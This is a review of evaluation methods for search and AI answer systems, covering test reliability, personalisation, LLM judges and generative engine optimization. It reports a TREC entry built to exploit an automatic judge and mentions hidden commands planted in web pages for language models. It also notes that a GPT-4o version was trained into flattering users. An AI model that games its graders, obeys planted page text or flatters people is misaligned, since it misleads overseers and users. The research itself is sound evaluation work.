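A ranking of systems can depend on which questions happen to be in the test, even when the questions are well chosen. Generalizability theory, from educational measurement, separates the sources of variation in test scores. Bodoff and Li (2007), in *Test theory for assessing IR test collections*, applied this kind of analysis to search, partly to help builders of test collections decide whether to add more judges or queries.

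Suppose every system answers the same questions. Some questions are harder than others, but that affects all the systems and doesn't change their order. What can change the order is the interaction between system and question, because one retriever may do unusually well on medical questions and another on sport. If σ²ₛ is the variance of the systems' true averages, σ²ₛq is the variance of the interaction (including random error), and n is the number of questions, the reliability of the comparison is

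$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sq}^2/n}$$

This is approximately the expected squared correlation between the systems' observed averages and their averages over unlimited questions of the same kind. In an invented example, nDCG has an interaction variance of 0.02. The systems in one group are fairly spread out, with variance 0.002 (standard deviation about 0.045), and those in the other are close together, with variance 0.0005.

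| Questions | Reliability, systems spread out | Reliability, systems close together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 160 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

To reach a reliability of 0.8, a common threshold, the first group needs 40 questions and the second needs 160. This difference may be why published advice varies so much. *Understanding and Predicting Characteristics of Test Collections in Information Retrieval* (2020) cites one study that found rankings unstable with 5 or 10 topics but stable with 25 or more, and another that recommends 150 topics to separate one system statistically from others.

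Even when the overall ranking is reliable, the order of two particular systems may be unreliable. With 40 questions, the difference between two systems in the example has a standard error of √(2 × 0.02/40), or about 0.03. For a difference of 0.03 to be twice its standard error, the test needs about 180 questions. Comparing several systems at once makes real differences harder to detect, and *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (2025) reports that such comparisons have almost no power to detect them when there are few topics.

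Search agents add variation of their own, because an agent may search differently each time and write different answers from the same documents. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, estimate the variance of a comparison between two agents as

$$V \approx \frac{1}{Q}\left(\sigma_{\text{question}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{search}}^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{T \times R}\right)$$

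Q is the number of questions, T the number of separate searches for each question, and R the number of answers written from each search's results. Increasing Q reduces all three terms, while increasing R reduces only the last. Ning and colleagues compared an agent that plans four queries in advance with one that adjusts its queries as it reads, using three designs of about 34 million tokens each. They scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

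| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The design with the most questions was the most precise, but it needed over twice as many searches as the one with five answers per search. When Ning and colleagues counted money instead of tokens, it was unclear which of those two gave better value. Even 446 questions didn't settle which agent was better, because the adjusting agent's 1.66-point lead had a 95% interval from −0.27 to 3.65.

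Making the answers more consistent didn't make the comparison more precise either. When Ning and colleagues set the model's randomness to zero, the disagreement rate between repeated answers fell from 14.3% to 3.4%, but most of the uncertainty came from other sources.

All these calculations assume that the test questions are a random sample of the questions users ask. Ten thousand synthetic questions would give a very precise estimate of performance on synthetic questions, but sample-size formulas cannot correct for any difference between those questions and the ones users ask.

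### Conversations with no history

A real user's exact question may still get a different answer in a test. Benchmark runs are normally stateless, so every model gets each question alone, under the same conditions and with no memory of earlier conversations. In everyday use, ChatGPT can draw on stored memories of its user, and Gemini can draw on the user's search history.

For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. The participants pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts each asked for five recommendations, such as restaurants, films or companies. The other four were benchmark questions, two from MMLU and two from ETHICS, a test of basic moral concepts. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly sent the same prompts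 through the API to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models the participants were using.

When the prompt asked for companies, the stateless runs recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%. In users' accounts, the figures were 35% and 37%. For all nine recommendation prompts, answers varied more between users than between stateless runs. A researcher who studied brand visibility with stateless runs alone would have greatly overestimated how many people are recommended Tesla.

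Wang, Ho and Koyejo attribute the difference to personalisation, but the two conditions may have differed in other ways. A chat product can have hidden instructions, settings and tools that a plain request to the model doesn't include. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of personalisation and any of these other factors. Running the prompts through the same products in new accounts would help show how much of the difference came from users' histories.

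They also tried three ways of simulating a user offline. The first put randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, before the question. The second used WildChat conversations relevant to the question, and the third gave the model a written profile of a user. The profiles tended to produce the most varied recommendations, even more varied than those in real accounts. A simulation could match the variety in real accounts but still replace Tesla with companies that real users rarely see, so a team would need to check how often each recommendation appears as well as how many different ones there are.

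The evidence about benchmark scores is more limited. The researchers chose four questions because their answers already varied in stateless runs, so the results can't show how much personalisation changes the answer to a typical question. A broader test used 514 MMLU questions and ten simulated users, but no real ones. With some of the simulation methods, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for every simulated user than in any stateless run.

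The variation between simulated users was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard, and Wang, Ho and Koyejo conclude that personalisation could completely reorder such rankings. That doesn't follow from variation within one model, because a user's history could lower every model's score by two points and leave the order the same. The order changes only if the same history affects models differently, as the choice of retriever affected agents differently on BrowseComp-Plus. A team could test this by giving several models the same fixed set of histories, which would keep the comparison fair and repeatable.

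Pasting the prompts kept the wording identical, which made the comparison cleaner but less like ordinary use, where people normally phrase their own questions and ask follow-ups. Someone looking for an employer in Ohio would probably mention Ohio. Real users' experiences may therefore differ more than the study found.

### Apparent and actual effectiveness

A person or a program has to judge how good a system's answer is. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) distinguish apparent effectiveness, a system's score under some evaluation, from actual effectiveness, how well it achieves what its designers care about. Most papers in the field try to raise apparent effectiveness and assume that actual effectiveness will follow.

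Early web tests at TREC show how this assumption can fail. Hyperlinks between pages are extremely helpful in web search, but several teams that tried using them to improve rankings in these tests concluded that they were at best no help and more likely made results worse. Thomas and colleagues explain that the tests' tasks and relevance criteria were unlike real web use. Suppose someone types the name of an airline. Hundreds of pages are about the airline, and an assessor who looks only at topic would accept any of them. The person probably wants the airline's own site, which is also the page that many others link to. The teams may have measured the effect of links on their test scores correctly, but a company that acted on the result would have discarded a very useful signal.

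Thomas and colleagues consider the best judge to be a first-party assessor, someone who has the need behind the question and knows the subject. They call these assessments "gold". Third-party assessors, who judge on someone else's behalf, are "silver" if they know the subject and "bronze" if they don't. LLM judges are also third parties, and Thomas and colleagues want them to face the same tests as crowd workers.

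Gold assessments aren't perfect either. In one study, judges who saw two nearly identical documents for the same information need gave both the same rating only 76% to 85% of the time. A real user's reaction can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI relied too heavily on users' thumbs-up ratings when developing a version of GPT-4o, and the resulting model flattered people and encouraged their anger and doubts. The ratings measured immediate approval, which was only part of what OpenAI wanted.

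Thomas and colleagues offer six principles for checking an evaluation:

| Principle | What the evaluator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target | States the quality precisely enough for others to apply | Decides whether a good answer is a correct one or one that satisfies the reader |
| Consider theoretical consistency | Checks that scores move as theory predicts | Adding results to the end of a ranking shouldn't make its score worse |
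| Consider reliability | Repeats the evaluation and tries other samples | Some A/B results at Bing differed by 20% depending on whether analysts grouped the data by interaction, session or person |
| Consider concurrent validity | Compares related measures | A metric may agree with clicks only because both favour query words in page titles |
| Consider predictive validity | Tests against gold assessments and outputs of known quality | A news metric should prefer the latest version of a story if that is the stated aim |
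| Examine results carefully | Reads individual cases and accepts some remaining error | Close reading revealed that simple keyword matches were fooling LLM judges |

The fourth principle is weak by itself because two measures can agree by sharing a fault. The fifth is more demanding, but gold assessments are expensive, and a sample collected for ranked lists may be of little use for judging written answers.

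### When a judge can also rank

If a language model can judge which documents are relevant, a search system can use the same model to rank them. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli et al., 2023) raised this problem early on. Rerankers can also serve as judges. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026), existing rerankers used this way outperformed the LLM judge UMBRELA in about 40% to 50% of cases.

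Clarke and Dietz (2024) show what can go wrong when an LLM replaces human assessors in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. In TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, the LLM judge UMBRELA and human assessors ranked 75 systems similarly, with a tau of 0.89. Upadhyay and colleagues analysed the results and concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual judgments. However, tau was only 0.51 among the top 20 systems.

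One of the 75 entries was designed to exploit automatic judging. Its team pooled documents from 15 preliminary rankings, used GPT-4o to grade them with a published judging prompt and compare the best ones in pairs, and ordered the documents mainly by those judgments. The entry ranked fifth according to UMBRELA and 28th according to the human assessors.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team reranked its results with UMBRELA's labels. The results consistently improved when scored with human labels, so an honest developer would have good reason to rerank this way. But tau between the system rankings based on UMBRELA's labels and those based on human labels fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems, and to −0.40 among the top five. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

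The tau of −0.40 is weak evidence because it comes from only five systems, which form ten pairs, three in the same order and seven in the opposite order. The human assessors also judged only 27 queries. With the interaction variance from the invented example, the standard error of a difference over 27 queries would be about 0.04, as large as the range of those twelve human scores. Once they all use the same reranker, the systems may be too similar to tell apart with 27 queries.

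The inflated scores are more convincing. A system that sorts documents by the judge's labels will score very well under that judge even if the labels are bad, so a high score is no longer evidence of quality.

Thomas and colleagues accept that systems can cheat an evaluation this way, but they object to treating every disagreement between people and an LLM judge as the LLM's mistake. Third-party human assessors make mistakes too. In earlier work by Thomas and colleagues, an LLM agreed with gold labels more often than these assessors did. To show that one judge is worse, a researcher has to compare both with gold labels or other evidence of what users want.

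Clarke and Dietz treat human labels as the standard because only people can decide what is useful to people. That argument is persuasive when the labels come from the person who asked the question, but less so when they come from an assessor who has to guess what that person wanted. On this point Thomas and colleagues seem right, and a drop from fifth to 28th doesn't by itself prove that UMBRELA was wrong about that entry. But their reply doesn't make UMBRELA usable for evaluating systems that already rank by its labels, because those systems would score high even if the labels were poor.

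Alaofi and colleagues suggest treating an LLM judge as "slow search", a slower system that evaluates and trains a faster one. The judge can then use a larger model or a fuller description of the user's need than a live system could. The judge and the live system stay separate only while the judge is too slow or expensive to use in production.

LLM judges may also favour systems like themselves. Rahmani and colleagues found that GPT-4 graded documents about a quarter of a grade higher than people did, on a four-grade scale. It gave systems based on GPT models a small extra advantage on one ranking measure, but no statistically significant one on nDCG. The extra advantage is much smaller than the general inflation but matters more, because raising every system's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

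### One judge or several

Judges can differ in which systems they prefer, even when no system has copied them. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, adds this to the reliability formula as σ²ₛⱼ, the variance of the interaction between system and judge. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

The error from a judge's bias doesn't depend on the number of questions. If a judge favors one system's style, having it grade another thousand answers won't remove the preference, but averaging over several judges can.

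Anand measured the effect on benchmarks for general chatbots. On MT-Bench, with current models judging on a scale from 0 to 5, the limit for a single judge was 0.798, just below the usual threshold of 0.8. The 95% interval ran from 0.68 to 0.87, so a single judge might be enough. With 30 questions, an estimated five judges were needed.

Changing the task helped more than adding judges. When the judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the limit rose to 0.986, although this test included only 11 systems and four judges. Comparing answers also introduced an order bias, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. An evaluator can balance this out by presenting every pair in both orders.

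Anand also reports that the service that passed requests to the judges initially returned a stored copy of the first response for 99.8% of repeated judgments, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. The same fault could easily mislead other researchers.

### Testing a judge with planted faults

A team that can't collect enough gold assessments can still make pairs of outputs where it knows which is better. Thomas and colleagues recommend controlled degradations, which means damaging an output or a system in one known way and checking whether its score falls. At Microsoft, they have degraded spelling correction and synonym handling to test relevance labels. They have also removed sources from a chatbot's answers to test measures of quality and grounding (how well the sources support an answer).

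A team could take 100 correct answers to food-storage questions, like the one about cooked rice, and make a copy of each with the storage time changed, for example from four days to fourteen. A judge that scores the original higher in 95 of the pairs can detect errors of that size, but one that does so in only 50 probably can't. The team can then make the error smaller to find the smallest one the judge detects. It should also reword some answers without changing any facts. If those scores fall too, the judge may be reacting to the wording instead of the error.

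The same pairs can help when judges disagree, because the team made the change itself and knows the correct verdict without treating either judge as the standard. Suppose an LLM judge catches 90 of the 100 errors and a human assessor, working quickly, catches 70. The team then has a reason to trust the LLM more on wrong storage times, though not on whether an answer is clear or useful.

Deliberately degraded answers test a judge only on faults that somebody thought of, and planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones generators make. The team must also be sure that the change makes the answer worse, since removing an unreliable source might improve it. For subjective qualities such as relevance, Thomas and colleagues count constructed examples as silver or bronze at best. A judge that passes will need new tests once developers start optimising for its scores, because their systems may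 learn to produce faults that the old pairs didn't include.

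## A worked case: making web pages more visible in AI answers

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of changing web pages so that answer engines cite them more often or draw on them more heavily. It is the counterpart of search engine optimization, which aims for a higher place in a list of links. A publisher might rewrite titles, add statistics or put a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ) on each page. Researchers have tested such changes by pasting stored pages into a prompt, running complete search systems, querying commercial engines and measuring traffic to a working website. Whether rewriting a page gets it cited more depends heavily on the kind of test.

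Some GEO methods are plainly manipulative, such as hiding commands to the language model in a page's text. Martinez proposes four tests for an honest rewrite: facts and their qualifications stay true, readers can verify any added statistics or quotations, the text contains no hidden instructions, and the page discloses commercial interests and treats competitors fairly. Most GEO researchers intend to study honest rewriting, but a rewrite can look harmless and still add statistics or quotations that readers can't verify.

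### Five pages already in the prompt

In *GEO* (2023), Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues introduced the term "generative engine optimization" and ran the first large test of the idea. For each of 1,000 questions, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the text of the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then chose one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it, and generated the answer again. They tried nine kinds of rewriting.

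To measure a page's visibility, they counted the words in the sentences that cite it, with less weight for later sentences:

$$\text{visibility}_i \propto \sum_{s \in S_i} |s|\, e^{-\text{pos}(s)/N}$$

Here S_i is the set of sentences that cite page i, |s| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(s) is the sentence's place in the answer, and N is the number of sentences. The scores are scaled so that the five pages' shares add up to 100, which makes 20 an equal share.

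Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, later repeated the nine rewrites on the same benchmark's questions. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the generator and took the five pages from a stored web collection. The two sets of results are:

| Rewrite | Share with GPT-3.5 Turbo | Share with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
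| None | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | 23.1 |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | 19.9 |
| Improve fluency | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Cite sources | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 | 20.9 |
| Adopt an authoritative tone | 21.3 | 22.1 |
| Use unusual words | 20.5 | 19.2 |
| Repeat likely search terms | 17.7 | 18.1 |

The rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is a relative gain of 41%, the main source of the popular claim that GEO can raise visibility by "up to 40%". In the later test, the gain from quotations was only 19%. The gain from statistics fell from 31% to 2%, while the gain from fluency held up better. It is unclear why the gains shrank, because the generator and the pages both changed, but a publisher would want a method that still works after both changes.

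The most successful rewrites in the original test are also the hardest to do honestly. In one of the paper's examples, the language model added an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to an article about robots and jobs. A publisher with no real statistic or quotation to add can't make the same kind of change and still pass Martinez's second test.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried some of the rewrites on Perplexity, a commercial answer engine. Adding quotations raised a page's share from 24.1 to 29.1, and adding statistics raised it to 26.2. According to Martinez, the researchers tested 200 examples and uploaded the pages as files. The test therefore shows that rewriting a page can change a real product's answers, but it doesn't show whether Perplexity would have found the page on its own.

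Wu and colleagues got much larger gains from AutoGEO, a system that learns rules for rewriting pages. For each question, a language model compares the two pages whose visibility differs most and explains the difference. AutoGEO merges thousands of these explanations into rules, such as covering a topic comprehensively, and a language model then rewrites pages to follow them. On a set of research questions, with the pages again already in the prompt, this raised a page's share from 20.2 to 43.8, compared with 27.8 for the best of the older rewrites. The paper's headline gain of 35.99% seems to be the average improvement of AutoGEO's two versions over that older rewrite, so the gain over an unaltered page is larger.

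### Share of the answer or order of citation

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) ran a wider test with a different measure and found much less encouraging results. It covers more than 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents across six domains. Three involve recommending products (retail goods, video games and books), and three involve answering questions (from web searches, news and debates). The test supplied a fixed set of documents for each question and measured whether the generator cited the rewritten document earlier than the original.

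With GPT-4o mini as the generator, they report statistically significant improvements in three of 54 combinations of method and domain. (Their results table has ten methods and six domains, or 60 combinations.) All three were in product recommendation. Adding a summary at the top moved a document up by 0.36 places for retail goods and 0.24 for video games, and combining several rewrites moved a document up by 0.18 places for retail goods. No method helped significantly in question answering, or in any domain when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the answers.

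The count of three successes understates how much the methods differed, because the significance test could detect only improvements. Adding statistics moved documents down by 0.53 places on web questions and 0.80 on debates, both more than five times the standard error. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, all ten rewrites moved retail products down, by 0.29 to 0.82 places.

The earlier paper's position-adjusted scores rose for eight of the nine rewrites. Puerto and colleagues describe those scores as showing a general decrease, and argue on that basis that their own findings don't contradict the paper. More likely, the two measures capture different things. If an engine cites a page third both times but gives it two sentences instead of one, the page's share of the words rises while its place stays the same. This is a question of construct validity, and neither measure shows whether more people will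 notice or visit the page.

Moving an unaltered document to the top of the prompt had a much larger effect than any rewrite. It improved the citation order by 2.77 places for retail goods and 0.87 for web questions. The effect depends on the model, however. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) rotated eight sources through every position in the prompt. The model behind ChatGPT cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. The model behind Gemini cited it about equally often in every position.

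### When competing pages change too

When competitors rewrite their pages too, the result for one page depends on what the others have done, which statisticians call interference.

When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility, while the top page lost 30.3%. They suggest that GEO could help small publishers compete with large ones. The five relative changes average a gain of 25%, but the pages' combined visibility did not change, because their shares still added up to 100%. The average can be positive because doubling a small share may reduce a large one by only a modest fraction.

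As Puerto and colleagues increased the number of documents using the same method from one to ten, the average gain per adopter shrank steadily towards zero. Part of this decline is inevitable, because one document can move up the citation order only if another moves down. The experiment also shows how quickly the gain shrinks.

A late adopter may still have good reason to rewrite. Suppose that five pages compete equally for an answer, and that a rewrite multiplies a page's weight by 1.5. With these invented figures, the page's share would be:

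| Other pages already rewritten | Share without a rewrite | Share with a rewrite | Gain from rewriting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 25.0 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 15.4 | 21.4 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 14.3 | 20.0 | 5.7 |

Once everyone has rewritten, every page is back at 20, the same as if nobody had. Puerto and colleagues compare these two cases. But the owner of the last unaltered page still gains 5.7 points by rewriting, because that page's share has fallen to 14.3. A publisher deciding whether to rewrite needs the last column, but judging whether GEO benefits publishers as a group requires a comparison with the case where nobody uses it.

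Martinez recommends testing several levels of adoption, such as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and measuring the effect on unaltered pages as well as rewritten ones. Neither shares nor ranks measure whether readers benefit. If all five publishers make their pages clearer, the answer may improve even though no page gains share or rank.

### Restoring retrieval and reranking

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, tested page rewriting in a complete search system. They sent 2,700 questions from nine domains to Google and stored 171,003 of the resulting pages. In their system, BM25 retrieves 100 passages, a reranker chooses the best ten, and GPT-5 mini writes the answer. They had a language model rewrite a page without giving it the question, put the new version back in the collection, and ran the same question again. The rewritten page therefore had to pass retrieval and reranking before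 GPT-5 mini could use it.

They also kept information that earlier benchmarks had discarded, namely each page's title, description, headings and schema markup (labels that tell software what a page contains). They tried ten kinds of rewriting on the body text, on this structural information, and on both:

| Version of the page | In the retriever's top 20 | In the reranker's top 10 | Cited in the answer |
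|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| New body text, average of ten methods | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| New structural information, average of ten methods | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Both, average of ten methods | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| New body text by AutoGEO | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

On average, rewriting the body text made a page less likely to pass each stage. AutoGEO had produced the largest gains with five fixed pages, but here it did the most harm, cutting citations by 22%. Kim and colleagues explain that AutoGEO makes pages much longer and dilutes the words that match the question. The invented food-storage example, in which a page's total citations fell although the generator cited it more readily, is therefore realistic.

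#### Pages that could only lose their place

The drop from 1.00 in the middle column results partly from how Kim and colleagues chose the pages. They drew every target from the ten pages that had already reached the generator, so a rewrite could push a target out of the top ten but not bring one in.

Even a neutral rewrite would produce some losses under this design, because closely ranked pages may swap places when the wording changes slightly. Of the target pages, 5.8% fell from tenth place to eleventh, just below the cutoff. Other pages might have risen from eleventh to tenth after a rewrite, but the study included none that started in eleventh place. Testing a neutral paraphrase of each page would have shown how much of the loss came from this reshuffling.

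The other two columns can move in either direction, but they describe the same selected pages. The experiment therefore tests whether a page that already does well keeps its place. It can't show whether rewriting helps a page that the engine currently misses, which is the problem many publishers want to fix.

Readers can also use the table to compare total and conditional effects. The generator can't cite a page that has dropped out of the top ten, so AutoGEO's overall citation rate of 0.39 comes entirely from the 0.58 of pages that stayed in it. Among those pages, the citation rate was 0.39/0.58, or about 67%, compared with 50% for the originals. This is consistent with AutoGEO making the generator more likely to cite a page, as Wu and colleagues found. It isn't proof, because the pages that dropped out may have been ones the generator rarely cited anyway.

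#### How much depends on the retriever

Kim and colleagues repeated the retrieval test with an embedding retriever, which compares meanings instead of exact words. AutoGEO's loss from the top 20 shrank from 36% to 2%, and the average loss for all ten methods from 9% to 2%. They conclude that the damage isn't specific to BM25. Both retrievers do show a loss, but most of the loss under BM25 seems specific to it. They don't report how often the generator cited pages found by the embedding retriever, so AutoGEO's total effect might be positive with that retriever.

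The benefit of new titles and descriptions may also come partly from the study's design. The retriever ranks each structural field separately and gives it the same weight as a passage of body text. Real search engines weight these fields differently, so a better description could matter much less there.

A purpose-built rewrite did better than all the others. It puts key names and numbers in the structural fields, states the main claim early in the body, and leaves good text alone. It raised the citation rate from 0.50 to 0.58, although only 80% of the pages stayed in the top ten. Kim and colleagues designed it after studying the other methods in the same test environment, so it needs to be tested on new questions. Still, the result suggests that a rewrite can raise citations in a complete system if its designer considers every stage.

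Results by domain don't transfer well between the two benchmarks. Shopping was the only domain in SAGEO Arena where every method lowered the citation rate, whereas all the significant gains in C-SEO Bench were in product recommendation.

### Citations by live engines

Commercial engines search a changing web with retrievers that outsiders can't inspect. Chen and Koudas queried ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity through their APIs every day for 90 days in 2026. They used 651 questions about home internet service in the United States and 55 about specialist business software, and collected 158,099 answers.

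Chen and Koudas compared existing pages rather than rewriting them. This introduces confounding, because pages with a particular feature may differ in other ways that affect citation. In the home internet data, pages with an FAQ block had 18.1% more citations than pages without one. When they compared only pages on the same website, those with an FAQ block had 3.4% fewer, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Summary boxes, author details, schema markup and page speed also appeared to help across websites, but had no significant association with citations within the same website.

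The reason is that heavily cited websites use these features more often. FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and on 23% in the least-cited quarter. Suppose a famous site and an obscure one each have 100 pages, and FAQ blocks appear on 43 of the famous site's pages and 23 of the obscure site's. Every page on the famous site gets 20 citations and every page on the obscure one gets five, with or without an FAQ block. Pages with the block then average 14.8 citations and the rest 11.4. The block appears to increase citations by 30%, although it has no effect on either site.

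Within websites, the features that remained associated with citations measured how well a page matched the questions. A title one standard deviation closer in meaning to a question was associated with 14.1% more citations, and a best-matching paragraph one standard deviation closer was associated with 15.5% more. Rewriting a title might not have the same effect, because publishers may also give more links and attention to the pages that answer common questions. For ChatGPT alone, a closer title had no measurable association with citations, though a closer paragraph did.

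#### What it means for retrieval to explain citations

All the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT citations among pages of the same website. Chen and Koudas then asked the same model the home internet questions 13 more times and recorded every page that its searches returned. How often a page appeared in the results, and how often it was in the top five, explained 32% of that variation. In the business software data, page features explained 10% and search results explained 30%, but that difference could be due to chance.

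Retrieval comes just before citation, so it reflects everything that got the page that far, including its wording and the links to it, and a publisher can influence it only through such things. The elevenfold difference in variation explained therefore doesn't show that retrieval matters eleven times as much as content. The share of variation a factor explains also doesn't measure the effect of changing it. If nearly every page on a site has a good title, titles will explain little of the difference between pages, but a page with a bad title could still lose its citations.

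The result does show how much a test can miss by supplying the sources. All 22,315 pages that ChatGPT cited in these repeated runs came from its search results. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those it ranked 11th to 20th. Its ranking followed similarity in meaning more closely than matching words, so the embedding retriever in SAGEO Arena may approximate ChatGPT's search better than BM25 does. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were missing from Google's top 50 for the same searches, so the top five Google results are a poor substitute for what ChatGPT reads.

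Instability makes it harder to measure a rewrite's effect on a live engine. Within a two-week period, about two thirds of the variation among pages of the same website was repeatable. For ChatGPT, only 14% was shared between periods ten weeks apart. A publisher who rewrites a page in July and checks again in September could therefore see a large change that the rewrite did not cause.

### Traffic to one website

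Visits are closer to what most publishers want than citations are. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (Watanabe and Nakayashiki, 2026) describes changes that Glasp, Watanabe and Nakayashiki's company, made to a large set of pages about YouTube videos in January 2026. Monthly visits from ChatGPT to the whole site grew 5.7-fold between January and May. But visits to the pages Glasp had not changed also grew 3.5-fold, presumably in large part because more people were using ChatGPT.

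Visits to the changed pages grew 6.1-fold, which is 1.75 times the growth of the unchanged ones. That ratio depends heavily on the starting month. Measured from December to May, it is 4.3, because visits to the changed pages tripled between December and January while visits to the unchanged pages rose by less than a third. Before the change, between July and December 2025, visits to the unchanged pages fell by two thirds, while visits to the pages that were later changed fell by one third. The unchanged pages therefore aren't a reliable guide to how much visits to the changed pages would have grown without the change.

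To allow for earlier trends, Watanabe and Nakayashiki fitted a model to the weekly ratio R of visits to changed and unchanged pages:

$$\log R_t = a + bt + D_t\,[\,j + c\,(t - t_0)\,] + \text{noise}$$

D is 0 before the change at time t₀ and 1 afterwards. The coefficient b measures the existing trend, j an immediate jump, and c any change in the trend. The estimated jump was 1.82-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.31 to 2.54.

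They then ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis as if the change had happened on various earlier dates. If the method is sound, these dates should rarely show a jump as large as the real one. About one in six did (p = 0.16), and the largest placebo jump had a coefficient of 0.65, compared with 0.60 for the real change. Watanabe and Nakayashiki call their result suggestive, which seems right.

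Even a clear result wouldn't have isolated the effect of rewriting. Glasp also merged duplicate addresses and created pages for addresses that AI crawlers had requested but that didn't exist. A March change in how the site filtered out automated visitors affected the figures too. The changes to the site may also have made ChatGPT favor Glasp as a whole. This interference would have helped the unchanged pages and made the estimate too low. Watanabe and Nakayashiki propose withholding the rewrite from a random selection of eligible pages next time, which would deal with most of these problems.

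### Which claims hold at which level of evidence

Martinez's survey sorts evidence about GEO into five levels, from A (closest to a publisher's real goal) to E. Each level applies to a particular claim, so one paper can contain evidence at several levels. Chen and Koudas published after the survey, but their daily measurements fit level B best.

| Level | Kind of study | What the evidence supports |
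|---|---|---|
| A | Randomised field trial, or a strong natural experiment with logs and controls | Glasp's package of changes may have increased visits from ChatGPT, but the placebo test leaves this uncertain |
| B | Repeated measurements of live commercial engines | Within a website, pages that match people's questions get more citations; FAQ blocks show no such advantage |
| C | Commercial engine that receives its sources from the researcher | Added quotations increased a page's share of Perplexity's answers |
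| D | Reproducible system with retrieval, reranking and generation | Most rewrites of body text reduced citations for pages that had already reached the generator |
| E | Fixed sources, or an LLM judge | Rewriting can change how much of an answer draws on a page, but no single method works across models and tasks |

The levels differ in both realism and the ability to show cause, so they can't be ranked on a single scale of strength. Level B is more realistic than level D, but an observational study at level B can't show what would happen if a publisher rewrote a page, while an experiment at level D can show this within its own system. To support the claim that a particular rewrite increases citations in real engines, a researcher would need either a randomised test on live pages or an effect that appears at several levels.

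Martinez rejects "GEO increases visibility by 40%" as a general claim, and the later evidence gives no reason to accept it. There is also no good evidence at any level that an honest rewrite gets a previously overlooked page into a commercial engine's results and keeps it there. Martinez has very low confidence that citation scores predict visits or sales.

The most consistently supported advice is to answer a question that people actually ask, in words close to theirs. This fits the within-website comparisons at level B. At level D, Kim and colleagues describe pages that rose in the reranking after gaining text that directly addressed the question, and others that fell because a rewrite had moved the answer further down. The live data give less reason to worry about placement, since the paragraph that best matched the questions was typically almost halfway down the page.

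## Whether offline results predict results with real users

A retriever with a higher nDCG is supposed to be better at helping people find what they want. Researchers have tested this directly by running the same systems on a benchmark and with users, then comparing the results. The user data came from laboratory volunteers, clicks on live sites and, more recently, votes on answers from language models that search the web. Some studies found close agreement and others found almost none, but many of the comparisons were too small to be conclusive.

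### Sign agreement and Kendall's tau

Suppose a team tests its current retriever, A, and three new ones, both offline and with users. The figures are invented:

| Retriever | nDCG | Visitors who say they found what they wanted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 0.40 | 62.0 |
| B | 0.42 | 61.0 |
| C | 0.43 | 63.0 |
| D | 0.45 | 62.5 |

Sign agreement is the share of comparisons in which the same system does better both offline and with users. All three new retrievers beat the current system, A, offline, but only C and D beat it with users, so sign agreement for comparisons with A is two out of three.

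Kendall's tau uses all six pairs. Users also did better with either C or D than with B, as the nDCG scores would suggest, but they did better with C than with D, contrary to the scores. The user results and nDCG scores agree on four pairs and disagree on two, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Without ties, tau is twice the sign agreement over all pairs, minus one.

Four systems provide very little evidence. If the user results were in random order, tau would be 0.33 or higher in 9 of the 24 possible orders. Both measures also ignore the size of the differences. Choosing D instead of C loses the team half a percentage point, while choosing B would lose two points. Pearson's correlation, r, accounts for size, but one unusually large difference can dominate it.

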